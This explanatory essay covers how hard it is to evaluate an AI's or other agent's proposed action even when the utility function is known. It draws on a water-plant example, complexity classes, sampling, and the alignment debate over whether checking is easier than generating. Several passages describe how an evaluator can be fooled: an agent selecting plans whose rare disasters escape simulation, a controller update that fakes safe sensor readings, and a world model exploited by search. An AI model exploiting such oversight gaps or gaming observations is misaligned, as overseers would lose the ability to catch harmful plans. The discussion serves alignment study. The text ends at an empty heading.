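# How hard it is to judge an action's consequences when the utility function is known

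## What is still unknown when the utility function is known?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The standard advice for acting under uncertainty is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it. An agent can follow this advice only if it can calculate that sum.

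Often an agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system, proposes an action that an evaluator has to judge. The evaluator, also called a verifier, overseer or judge, accepts the action, rejects it or gives it a score. Suppose the evaluator has the right utility function written down and has no doubts about it. Some of the work of judging is then done, and this section is about how much remains.

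The question in this form comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names the choice of the right objective function as one of two major obstacles in that field. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a further difficulty in a 2016 online exchange about a plan to infer human values from human behaviour. He held that even with a complete description of the utility function, no one could evaluate it efficiently on possible actions without further assumptions about the function, which he did not expect to hold.

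### Net value

An action is good or bad only in comparison with something else. The baseline is what happens if the agent does not take the proposed action, and the net value of an action *a* is the difference in expected utility between the two:

V(a) = E[U | do a] − E[U | do baseline]

The probabilities have to describe what would follow from taking the action, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. Water plants that install emergency software updates may well have worse water than plants that install none, but that is no reason to refuse an update, because water problems prompt the updates.

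Take such a plant as the running example. Its software sets the chlorine dose and schedules the pumps, and an agent proposes an update. The evaluator's utility is litres of safe water delivered over the coming year, minus cost, with each dollar counting as 500 litres. The plant delivers 100 million litres a day. The update costs $100,000, which is worth 50 million litres, and its better pump schedule would deliver another 365 million litres over the year. With probability *p*, though, it contains a dosing fault that spoils 3,000 million litres, a month's supply, before anyone catches it. (All these figures are invented.) In millions of litres, and with a baseline in which the plant simply carries on, the net value is:

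V = 365 − 50 − 3,000p = 315 − 3,000p

The update is worth 285 million litres if *p* is 1% and −285 million litres if *p* is 20%. Its value changes sign at 10.5%, and the evaluator cannot work out from the utility function whether *p* is above or below that.

The choice of baseline can change the answer just as much. Suppose the old software has a security hole, that an intruder will use it to spoil a month's supply with probability 10%, and that the update closes it. The update then avoids an expected loss of 300 million litres. Even with a 20% chance of a dosing fault, its expected outcome is 15 million litres better than keeping the old software. An evaluator who assumed that everything would otherwise stay as it is today would have rejected the update. The baseline can also include other actions. If the city would otherwise buy a rival patch next month, the update should be compared with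 a future that includes that patch.

### Facts, a world model and computation

So the utility function is one of four things the evaluator needs. The others are the facts of the case, a world model (a description of how actions lead to outcomes, with probabilities) and the computation that joins them all into a number. At the water plant, the evaluator still has to find out roughly the following:

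- what the code in the update does, which version the controllers run now, whether the security hole exists, and how much treated water sits in the reservoirs;
- how chlorine levels respond to dose, flow and temperature, how often dosing software fails after an update, and how long the staff take to notice unsafe water;
- what the new code would do under each combination of demand, pump failure and sensor failure that the year might bring, how likely each combination is, and what the old code would do in the same conditions.

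The first line lists facts, the second belongs to the world model, and the third is computation. An AI system that plans on its own needs similar parts. Conjecture, an AI safety company, divides such a planner into sensors and actuators, a component that updates its picture of the present, a world model that simulates possible futures, and a utility function that scores them. The other parts have to supply these futures before the utility function can score them.

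Chess shows that judging an action can require more computation than is available, even when nothing else is missing. Players know what counts as winning, see the whole board and know the rules, so their utility function, facts and world model are all complete. A grandmaster can still be unable to say whether a given move wins or loses against best play. As Conjecture points out, chess programs such as Deep Blue relied on hand-made rules of thumb to value positions in the middle of a game, and later systems learned an approximation instead. Researchers call the grandmaster's kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from what one already knows. Christiano gave it as the reason in the 2016 exchange. An evaluator at a water plant has the same problem, and also has missing facts and an unreliable world model.

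In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, Christiano considers avoiding these difficulties by attaching the numbers to actions instead of outcomes. He first defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then defines a second function, which gives each action the score he would give it after the same kind of reflection. With this second function, nobody has to settle in advance what "do a" means or which probabilities to put on possible worlds, and an action is smaller and more familiar than a whole world. But the reflection now has to include working out the consequences, and Christiano grants that a successful AI will have to reason about expected utility anyway. He writes that "we can't dodge this algorithmic problem with a sleight of hand". Knowing the second function therefore means knowing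 how the scores are defined, but nobody has carried out the long inquiry needed to find them.

Christiano argues in the essay that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI it guides, because consequences that the AI cannot anticipate cannot affect its choice. If that is right, an evaluator whose scores are meant to guide an agent needs to foresee only what the agent can foresee. Arbital's *Informed oversight* sets the same standard, but warns that even an evaluator smarter than the agent can fail to meet it, because the agent may have had thoughts while forming its proposal that the evaluator never had.

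### States of the world and observations

The utility function in the example counts litres of safe water, which is a fact about the world. A function that counted litres flowing past a chlorine sensor while the sensor showed a safe reading would be more convenient, because the evaluator could compute it exactly from the plant's logs. But that function would also give the highest score to an update that makes the controller repeat the last good reading whenever a sensor drops out, which would improve the logs without changing the water.

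Conjecture illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI that maximises the number of paperclips. If its utility depends on the paperclips it observes, those out of view don't count, so it does best by watching the ones it has instead of making more. Adding sensors or taking old ones offline for maintenance also disrupts the function. If the utility depends instead on the AI's internal estimate of the state of the world, paperclips out of view do count. But whoever writes the function has to know how the AI represents the world, and the function breaks if the AI learns something that changes that representation. Taylor and colleagues include a version of this problem among their eight open problems. They ask how to build systems that pursue goals about the environment itself when those systems receive only sensory data.

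An evaluator can know the utility function perfectly and still not know the utility of the year that has just ended. The premise that the evaluator knows which outcomes are better makes sense only for a function over states, since a better log is not in itself a better outcome. A function over observations is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing. Nobody can read the value of a function over states off an instrument, even afterwards. A month after the update goes in, the evaluator will still be inferring from laboratory samples and hospital admissions whether the water was safe.

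Assuming that the utility function is known is also optimistic. Conjecture thinks that writing down a fixed utility function for a complex goal in the open world is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and expects AI systems to learn theirs from examples, with some error. An evaluator with an imperfect utility function has to deal with these errors on top of any difficulty that would remain with a perfect one.

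### What we value, what the action will do, whether the agent means well

People arguing about a proposal tend to confuse these questions. Two members of the city council may argue over the update as if one of them cared less about safe water, when they agree on the value of a litre and disagree about whether *p* is closer to 1% or 20%. Discussing values further won't resolve this, so they need someone who has read the code.

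The agent's intentions also don't settle whether its proposal is good. A conscientious engineer who shares the evaluator's exact utility function can propose an update that cuts off a district because she has never heard of a valve that someone replaced years ago, and a contractor who cares only about his invoice can propose an excellent one. An agent that means well would mention any fault it had found, so its silence is some evidence that the proposal is sound, but the agent can't mention faults it doesn't know about.

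A proposal can also mislead without any ill will. Conjecture observes that a planner searching for the best plan acts as an adversary to an imperfect world model, because the search selects for situations that the model gets wrong in the plan's favour. It adds that this can happen even with a perfect "utility oracle", a function that returns the correct utility of any state. Suppose that the agent's software generates 1,000 candidate updates, each with a true net value of zero, and that the world model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100 million litres. On average, the candidate that looks best will appear to be worth about 324 million litres, and the agent will propose it in good faith. If the evaluator checks it with the same world model, it will get the same figure and approve the update.

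### Four verdicts

Someone who asks "Is this a good action?" may want any of at least four different verdicts. In the update example, leaving aside the security hole, suppose the chance of a dosing fault is 5% and the city could first run the update for a month on a spare controller. The test would lose 30 million litres by delaying the benefits and cost another $20,000, equivalent to 10 million litres, but it would reduce the chance of a fault to 0.5%. The thresholds in the table are examples, and an evaluator would have to choose their own.

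| Verdict | What has to be true | The update, installed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Best available | No other option has higher expected utility | Fails: it is worth 165 million litres, and testing first is worth 260 million |
| Net positive | V(a) is above zero | Passes: 165 million litres |
| Probably harmless | At most a 10% chance of ending more than 100 million litres below the baseline | Passes: the chance is 5% |
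| Not catastrophic | At most a 0.1% chance of losing a month's safe water | Fails: the chance is 5% |

The verdicts can also differ in other ways. For example, an update that costs $100,000 and changes nothing is harmless by the table's standard and certainly not catastrophic, but it wastes money.

An evaluator with all the facts, a sound world model and unlimited time would only need to know which available action is best, because the utility function already weighs a lost month of water against everything else. The other verdicts are for evaluators who lack any of these. To call an action the best available, the evaluator has to compare it with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. To call it net positive, the evaluator needs only the sign of V. A rough estimate is enough for that when V is far from zero, but even a careful one may get the sign wrong when V is close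 to zero. Some of the research topics that Taylor and colleagues list amount to settling for less than the best. Under "mild optimization" they ask how to build systems that stop once a goal is pretty well achieved, and under "impact measures" how to get systems to pursue their goals with minimal side effects.

Ruling out catastrophe from experience takes a long record, even though the evaluator can ignore every outcome except the very worst. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fault is below 10%, an evaluator needs to see about 30 comparable installations without one. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000, and few cities have a supplier with a record that long. A switch that restores the old software as soon as an independent meter finds the chlorine out of range might justify the same verdict with a much shorter record, provided that the update cannot interfere with the switch or the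 meter.

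## How much computation does it take to evaluate a known plan?

Suppose the evaluator at the water plant receives all the missing information: the code of the update, a correct inventory of the plant, and a world model with the right probability for every pump failure and every surge in demand. Like the chess player, the evaluator then has enough information to determine the update's net value, but still has to calculate it.

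The amount of computation depends on the plan. If the plan is a list of commands and chance plays no part, one simulated run is enough. If the plan involves chance, loops or an opponent, finding an exact answer can take too long to be practical. Approximate answers often take far less computation, but rare disasters are an important exception.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the plant has 30 pumps and valves, and each can be working or broken, there are about a billion combinations (2^30). A computer that examines a billion combinations a second finishes in about one second, but it needs 13 days for 50 components and more than 36 years for 60. A computer twice as fast can handle one more component in the same time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the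 example of a diner at a salad bar with 30 ingredients, some of which taste terrible together. A diner who imagines one salad per second needs 34 years to be sure of finding the best one.

Theorists count a problem as tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial time. Work that doubles with every added component grows exponentially, and they count it as intractable. The classes below contain yes-or-no questions:

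- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. "Does this list of commands fill the reservoir, starting from the plant's present state?" is one of them, if every command has a known effect.
- NP contains the questions for which a yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is "Does any combination of failures empty the reservoir?" Someone who knows such a combination can prove it by naming it, but someone who doesn't may have to search through them all.
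- co-NP contains the questions for which a no has such a proof, for example "Does the reservoir stay full under every combination of failures?"
- PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time, contains questions about majorities, for example "Does the reservoir stay full under more than half of the combinations?" Naming one combination proves nothing here, and the obvious method is to count.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

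Beyond all of these are the undecidable questions, which no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which lie inside PP, which lies inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that even PSPACE is larger than P, but almost all complexity theorists believe that NP is. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. So if NP is larger than P, no fast method solves every instance of a PP-complete problem exactly.

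### The planning model

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the complexity class of plan evaluation for several kinds of plan. Its model has a finite set of states, a known starting state, some goal states and a list of actions. Each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. The value of a plan is the probability that it reaches a goal. Judging a plan means deciding whether its value exceeds a given threshold, and finding one means deciding whether any plan up to a given size has a value above that threshold.

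In their small example, someone wants to build a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time, and building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. Digging twice produces a moat in three cases out of four, so a plan to dig twice and then build has a value of 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A plan to dig up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, and then build has a value of 0.46875 and needs less digging on average.

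Littman and colleagues describe a way to convert expected utility into the probability of reaching a goal, which they credit to Anne Condon. The method rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds an artificial goal state. At each step, the plan reaches this state with a probability proportional to the reward it earns. The chance of reaching the state then equals the plan's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Deciding whether an action has positive net value therefore means judging a plan with the value of the baseline as the threshold, and that value has to be calculated separately.

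### From one run to an endless one

If every action has a single known effect, the evaluator can run the plan once and look at the result, so the problem is in P. This assumes that the world model is a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In *Causal Theories of Action*, Lang and colleagues (2003) studied world models made of causal rules, from which the evaluator has to deduce the next state. They found that with such models, predicting even one step from a fully known start is intractable.

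Now suppose that the effects are still certain, but nobody knows which valves are open, so the plan has to work from every possible starting state. To confirm that the plan works, the evaluator may have to try every start, but one run from a single bad start is enough to show that it fails. The question of whether the plan works is therefore in co-NP. Littman and colleagues find the same class for a plan that leaves the order of some steps open and has to be good enough in the worst order.

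When the plan only has to succeed with some probability, the question moves up to PP. The standard PP-complete problem is MAJSAT, which asks whether a logical formula is true under more than half of the ways to set its variables. Take the formula

x AND (y OR z)

and let x mean that the valve to the standby reservoir is open, while y and z mean that the first and the second pump work. The district has water if the formula is true. Of the eight settings, three make it true: x with y alone, x with z alone, and x with both. Three is not a majority of eight, so the answer to MAJSAT is no. In other words, if a fair coin decides each of the three, the district has water with probability 3/8.

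The settings of three variables are easy to list, but 60 variables have 2^60 settings. Littman and colleagues prove that judging plans is just as hard by turning any such formula into a one-step plan. The step flips a coin for each variable and then works out whether the formula is true. Even a one-step plan can therefore be hard to judge.

A related problem, E-MAJSAT, lets someone choose the first few variables and leaves the rest to chance. If the operator controls the valve, she can set x to true, after which three of the four remaining settings bring water, so the answer is now yes. Finding a plan has this form because the agent chooses the actions and chance determines what follows. If the operator controls all three variables, the problem becomes ordinary satisfiability, which is NP-complete, and if she controls none, it is MAJSAT again.

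Plans with loops are even harder to evaluate. A plan that repeats a step until some condition holds may pass through a large share of the plant's 2^60 states before it stops. The evaluator needs only 60 bits of memory to track the current state, but may not have time to follow the whole run. Evaluating such plans is PSPACE-complete, even when the plan repeats a single action and its effects are deterministic.

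Opponents can have the same effect. If the plan fixes a reply to everything the opponent might do and there is no chance involved, one winning line for the opponent shows that the plan fails, so the question is again in co-NP. But an agent often proposes only the next move, as in chess. That move is good if the agent has an answer to every reply, then another answer to every further reply, and so on. Stenseke lists the logical version of this nested question as PSPACE-complete.

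A computer could eventually answer all these questions, because the world has finitely many states. This is no longer guaranteed if the plan can use unlimited memory and has no deadline. For example, the plan might be "run this program and open the valve when it stops". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every such plan, whether the valve will open. A deadline makes the question decidable again, because the evaluator can run the program until the deadline and see whether it stops.

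### Compact descriptions, and judging compared with finding

Littman and colleagues consider two ways to describe the same world. A flat description lists every state and the probability of moving from each state to every other. A compact description lists on/off variables and how each action changes them. For a plant with 60 on/off components, the compact description might fill a few pages, while the flat one would list 2^60 states.

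Judging a plan with fixed steps is easy with a flat description. The evaluator keeps a table with the probability of every state, updates it after each step and finally adds up the probabilities of the goal states. The problem belongs to PL, a class inside P. With a compact description, the same table would have 2^60 rows, and the problem is PP-complete. The plant is no more complicated in the second case. The difference is that writing the flat list already takes an exponential amount of work, so the work of evaluating the plan is small relative to the length of the list. Real evaluators get something like the compact description, because nobody can write out the flat one.

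Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. NP^PP is the class of questions that a computer could answer by guessing a plan correctly and then solving a PP problem about it.

| World | Plan | Judging a given plan | Finding a good enough one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, no chance | Fixed sequence | P | NP |
| Flat, with chance | Fixed sequence, or branches without loops | PL | NP |
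| Flat, with chance | Order left open, worst order counts | co-NP | NP |
| Flat, with chance | Order left open, average over all orders | PP | NP |
| Compact, with chance | Fixed sequence, or branches without loops | PP | NP^PP |
| Compact, with or without chance | Loops allowed | PSPACE | PSPACE |

In the first, second and fifth rows, finding a plan means guessing one and then judging it, so finding is at least as hard as judging and probably harder. For plans with loops, the two are equally hard. In the fourth row, judging is probably harder, because an agent looking for a good plan can stick to plans with a fixed order, which are easy to judge, while an evaluator given a plan with the order left open has to average over every order it allows. Even within these models, then, whether checking is easier than finding depends on the form of the plan. The wider dispute over that question also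 involves evidence from outside such models.

### Sampling

An engineer can still simulate the year a few thousand times and average the results. The compact descriptions that Littman and colleagues use make this easy, because a computer can draw the next state by flipping a weighted coin for each variable in turn.

The number of runs this takes is surprisingly modest. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 implies that the average of *n* independent runs lies within *e* of the true expected utility, with probability at least 1 − *d*, if

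n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For *e* = *d* = 0.01, the formula gives about 26,500 runs. It doesn't include the number of pumps and valves, so a bigger plant makes each run slower but doesn't require more runs.

Sampling therefore removes most of the apparent difficulty of PP. If a formula with 60 variables is true under 70% of its settings, a few hundred random settings will show that it is true under a majority. The exact problem is hard because the share of settings that make the formula true may exceed one half by a single setting in 2^60. Detecting a margin that small by sampling would take more than 10^36 random settings.

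In the water plant example, leaving aside the security hole, the outcomes with and without a dosing fault differ by 3,000 million litres. If the chance of a fault is 5%, the net value is 165 million litres, or 5.5% of that difference, and the evaluator needs about 880 runs to get the sign right with 99% confidence. If the chance is 10.4%, just below the break-even point of 10.5%, the net value is only 3 million litres and the evaluator needs about 2.6 million runs. But a wrong verdict would then lose the city only an expected 3 million litres, which the plant delivers in under an hour. When sampling is slow because the net value is close to zero, the evaluator usually loses little by guessing.

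### Rare disasters

An evaluator that estimates an action's value by sampling can miss a rare but huge loss. Suppose that an action almost always yields +1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding −10 million. Its expected value is about −9, so the evaluator should reject it. But if the evaluator simulates the action 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that every run will yield +1. The estimate is then exactly 1, and because the runs all gave the same result, the evaluator can't tell from them that the estimate is wrong.

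Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it depends on the full range of outcomes, which is now 10 million wide, so it requires more than 3 trillion runs to get the sign right with 99% confidence. Counting disasters takes fewer runs, since about 4.6 million give a 99% chance of seeing at least one. To approve a safe action of the same kind, the evaluator has to establish that the chance of disaster is below one in ten million, the point where the action breaks even. For 95% confidence, that takes about 30 million runs without a disaster. On one computer, those runs would take about eight hours at a millisecond each, or 57 years at a minute each.

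Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, state as a general rule that the number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within a given percentage of its value grows in proportion to one over that probability. The evaluator therefore needs to know roughly how small the probability is before deciding how many runs to make. If disaster strikes under only one of the 2^60 combinations, random runs will practically never find it. In the networks that Dagum and Chavez study, even deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard.

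Someone who knows where the danger lies can do much better, for example by starting the simulation just before the critical moment. Dagum and Chavez also give an algorithm that estimates a small probability by estimating a series of larger ones, each of which is at least one half and takes a moderate number of runs. Its running time stays polynomial only if the variables influence each other weakly enough.

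### Rare evidence

Sampling also becomes slow when the evaluator wants to use an unusual observation. Suppose two separate meters both read low, which happens in one hour out of 100,000, and the evaluator wants the probability of a dosing fault given both readings. The simplest method is to simulate many hours and discard those without both low readings. To end up with 26,500 usable hours, the computer has to simulate about 2.65 billion.

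Researchers study such problems in Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. Gregory Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* shows how to solve decision problems with the algorithms that compute probabilities in these networks, so results about the difficulty of computing those probabilities bear directly on expected utility. In 1990 Cooper proved that computing them exactly is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode any satisfiability problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard, and that random sampling does not avoid this difficulty in general unless a widely held belief about complexity is false.

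For example, suppose that an alarm sounds under every dangerous combination of the plant's 60 components, that each combination has a chance of one in 2^60, and that a loose wire also sets off the alarm with the same chance. If the alarm sounds, the probability of danger is zero if no combination is dangerous, because the wire must be the cause, and at least one half if any combination is. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within 0.2 would therefore know whether a dangerous combination exists, which is the NP question from the list above. Always answering "one half" keeps the error to at most 0.5. Guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard, according to *Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an AI textbook.

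Hoeffding's inequality is consistent with all this because it applies to runs that the evaluator can draw freely. Once there is evidence, the evaluator needs runs that match it, and the difficulty is producing them.

Some networks are easier to approximate. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that gives good approximations in polynomial time, provided that no change in a variable's causes raises or lowers the probability of any of its values by too large a factor. He concludes that near-certainty makes approximation hard, because near-certain links allow a network to encode a logical puzzle. This makes software harder to judge, since it consists largely of steps that follow from earlier ones with certainty. Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that if probabilities may be arbitrarily close to zero, a single observed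 variable is enough to make approximation NP-hard.

### The complexity of ethics

In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) compared the time it takes to evaluate an action under hedonism, consequentialism (which judges by outcomes) and deontology (which judges by duties and rules). He found hedonism the least complex and put the other two in equivalent complexity classes. If he is right, judging an action by duties instead of consequences would not move the problem to an easier class.

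Stenseke begins with a consequentialist machine that can consult an oracle, which returns the moral value of any action or plan in a single step. Choosing the best of *n* single actions takes *n* consultations. If the machine can combine actions into plans, it has to consult the oracle about every combination, and the number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional action. The number grows faster if the order of the actions also matters. Four actions give 15 combinations if order is ignored and 64 if it matters.

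The oracle in this example has already done everything described as difficult in this section, but it is still hard to judge whether a plan is the best available. To find out only whether one plan is net positive, an evaluator would consult the same oracle twice, once for the plan and once for the baseline.

Stenseke then removes the oracle, so the results on Bayesian networks apply. He also considers agents that see only part of their surroundings and act with no time limit, for which finding the best policy is undecidable. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", where "perfect" means finding the exact optimum every time. Stenseke mostly sets approximations aside, partly because anyone who accepts one has to say how large an error is tolerable. An evaluator with a known utility function can decide this by measuring the loss from an error in litres and comparing it with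 what it would lose by computing further.

Some consequentialists would reply that they never meant anyone to carry out the calculation. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard of right action, not as a strict decision procedure. This reply may defend the theory, but the evaluator still needs some procedure for accepting or rejecting the update.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

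Complexity classes describe worst cases. If a problem is PP-complete, any fast exact method would probably fail on some instances, but the update an evaluator has to compute may not be one of them. Small problems are easy in any class, since a plant with five on-off valves has only 32 combinations. A problem in P may still be impractical to solve, because a method that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial time.

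Larger problems often have a structure that makes them manageable. If 60 on/off components form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the method Stenseke describes needs a few hundred elementary steps instead of 2^60. Such methods still work if the network is somewhat more complex than a chain. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random problems from PP behaved much like random problems from NP, for which good rules of thumb already existed.

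This is a strong objection to concluding from the complexity classes alone that evaluators are helpless. Engineers do judge complicated plans, and an evaluator can make the job easier by refusing plans with loops or with steps in no fixed order. But the plant itself must have the structure, not only the model of it. Stenseke warns that a network simple enough to compute with may leave out real causal links. In a model that links the components in a simple chain, a power cut that stops ten pumps at once might look like ten separate accidents and so seem almost impossible.

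The objection also assumes that the evaluator will mostly see ordinary plans, which depends on who chooses them. Suppose an agent searches through thousands of candidates and proposes whichever scores best over 10,000 simulated runs. A safe plan that always yields 0.9 will score 0.9. The plan with the one-in-a-million disaster has a 99% chance of scoring 1, so the agent will nearly always prefer it to the safe one. An evaluator who checks the proposal with another 10,000 runs will very probably find nothing wrong.

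## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

The complexity classes don't settle whether checking a plan takes less work than finding it. Alignment researchers have long argued about this question, which they frame as whether "verification" is easier than "generation". If checking is much easier, people can give AI systems work they couldn't do themselves and reject the bad results. Otherwise, they have to trust the systems or do without the work.

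### Leike's principle

Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but checking that every row, column and box contains each digit once takes a minute. Sudoku, on grids of any size, belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks besides formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers compare smartphones they couldn't build. Reviewing an employee's work takes a firm much less time than the employee spends doing it, but the reviews must carry some information, or promotions and dismissals would be more or less random.

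Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference whose organisers once had two committees judge some of the same papers independently. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and reviewers can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike says only that the principle seems to hold for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

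He needs the principle because he wants AI systems to do alignment research while people check it. He adds that if this research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would have a problem too, because nobody who solved alignment could convince anyone else. But the fact that this would be bad isn't evidence that the research is easy to judge.

Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Few buyers can test a food supplement without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad ones. The exception closest to the water plant is code that might be malicious. Programmers usually check code partly by running it, and if they can't risk that, Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch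 than to find a hidden flaw.

### Wei's conditions

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) describes some tasks that are easier to check than to do, some that are about equally hard, and some that are harder to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing it on a general population would take years.

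Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
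4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions are easy to rank, so that the check does more than pass or fail them.

At the water plant, the known utility function meets the first condition. It also helps with the last, since anyone who knows how many litres each update would deliver can rank the updates. It doesn't help with the other three, because an update's results take months to come in, the city has only one plant to try updates on, and a dry summer can change the year's total more than the software does.

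Preparation can make checking easier. As Wei points out, anyone with the answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. The plant could build a library of simulated pump failures once and run every future update against it. But the tests will miss any failure that nobody thought to include.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can quickly check that the 11 fit and measure the outer hexagon, but it can't as easily check that no smaller one would work. AlphaEvolve can make progress without knowing this, because each answer only has to beat the previous one. For the same reason, it is easier to confirm that an action is net positive than that it is the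 best available.

Wei's law is about training, which can work with a check that is right on average over thousands of attempts, but an evaluator deciding whether to approve a single update needs the check to be right about that update.

### The program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the optimists base their intuition on a biased sample. Problems in NP have quickly checkable answers by definition. So even if some of them are hard to solve, that only shows that checking is easier than finding for problems whose answers are easy to check.

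His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A checker who runs the program will get the answer if it halts, but a program still running after a year might stop later or run forever. The writer's job is easier because she can choose a program she understands, while the checker has to judge any program submitted.

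Wentworth suspects a similar bias in everyday examples, since people tend to outsource work they can check. Leike's example of sports illustrates this. He says that any sport worth watching is easy to judge, but this is presumably because contests nobody can judge don't attract spectators.

### Furniture and contracted code

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the argument to the contents of his house. He believes that if he researched almost any object there in depth, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed chair and screen make him hold his neck at an awkward angle. His neck hurts hours later, and it takes him some time to work out why. Buyers who don't notice such a fault won't pay extra to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it.

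He gives no count of good and bad objects, and he concedes that testing the claim would take a lot of resources. One commenter reported the opposite experience, saying that the more he learned about popular products, the more clever features he found that he would never have thought of.

Some of Wentworth's other examples depend on not knowing what one wants. He can't tell which fridge is best by his own long-term values because he can't state those values precisely. An evaluator with a known utility function doesn't have this problem, and could easily choose a fridge if the function were quick to compute for each one.

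Two of his examples remain difficult even with a known utility function. In one, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. If each worker has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product works only 37% of the time. A failure raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake from 1% to only about 1.6%, so even after seeing the product fail, a manager has learned very little about that worker.

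In another example, a contractor delivers a large piece of code to control a city's water system. Software can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth thinks writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Knowing that the city wants safe water doesn't remove this work, because somebody still has to specify what the controller should do for every combination of sensor readings.

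Critics replied that Wentworth's examples show that checking is hard, while the optimists had said only that it is easier than finding. A buyer who misses the faults in a fridge, they said, would do much worse at building one. The critics are right about what the optimists said, but someone who has to accept or reject a plan also needs checking to be feasible. If finding a good plan takes a thousand years and checking it takes ten, checking is a hundred times easier but still too slow for a city that has to decide within a week.

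If a plan is harder to check than to find, the evaluator can ignore the proposal and make their own plan, as Leike suggests for suspicious code. This fails only when the evaluator can neither check the proposal nor make a plan, which is likely when the agent is an AI system doing work that people can't.

### Yudkowsky's two claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He claims that people cannot inspect an AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect through a huge world that they don't fully understand. He also claims that no output people can check is powerful enough to save them by stopping everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He reasons that since people can't do this today, an AI that can must have learned something about the world that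 they don't know, so they can't work out everything its plan would do.

Taken literally, the claim about inspection would also apply to human-made bridges and vaccines, which take effect in the same poorly understood world. People judge those partly by trying them on a small scale. Yudkowsky answers that the first failure of a powerful enough AI would leave nobody alive to try again. His claim is therefore most convincing for actions that can't be tested in stages.

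People can often follow an explanation of something they could never have found, which leaves a gap in the argument about powerful plans. Yudkowsky tries to close it with the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw the correct design wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they had never heard of. But they could build the machine and feel the cold air, which would confirm that it did what its designer promised. They still wouldn't know whether the coolant was poisonous, which also affects the machine's net value.

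Christiano considers the claim about checkable outputs probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says checking is much easier than finding in nearly every field of research and development. It is easier to verify that a graphics chip works than to build one, and easier to verify that general relativity explains the existing observations than to come up with it. Both examples have a definite test, and testing a bad chip or a bad theory does little harm.

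### Sending the plan back

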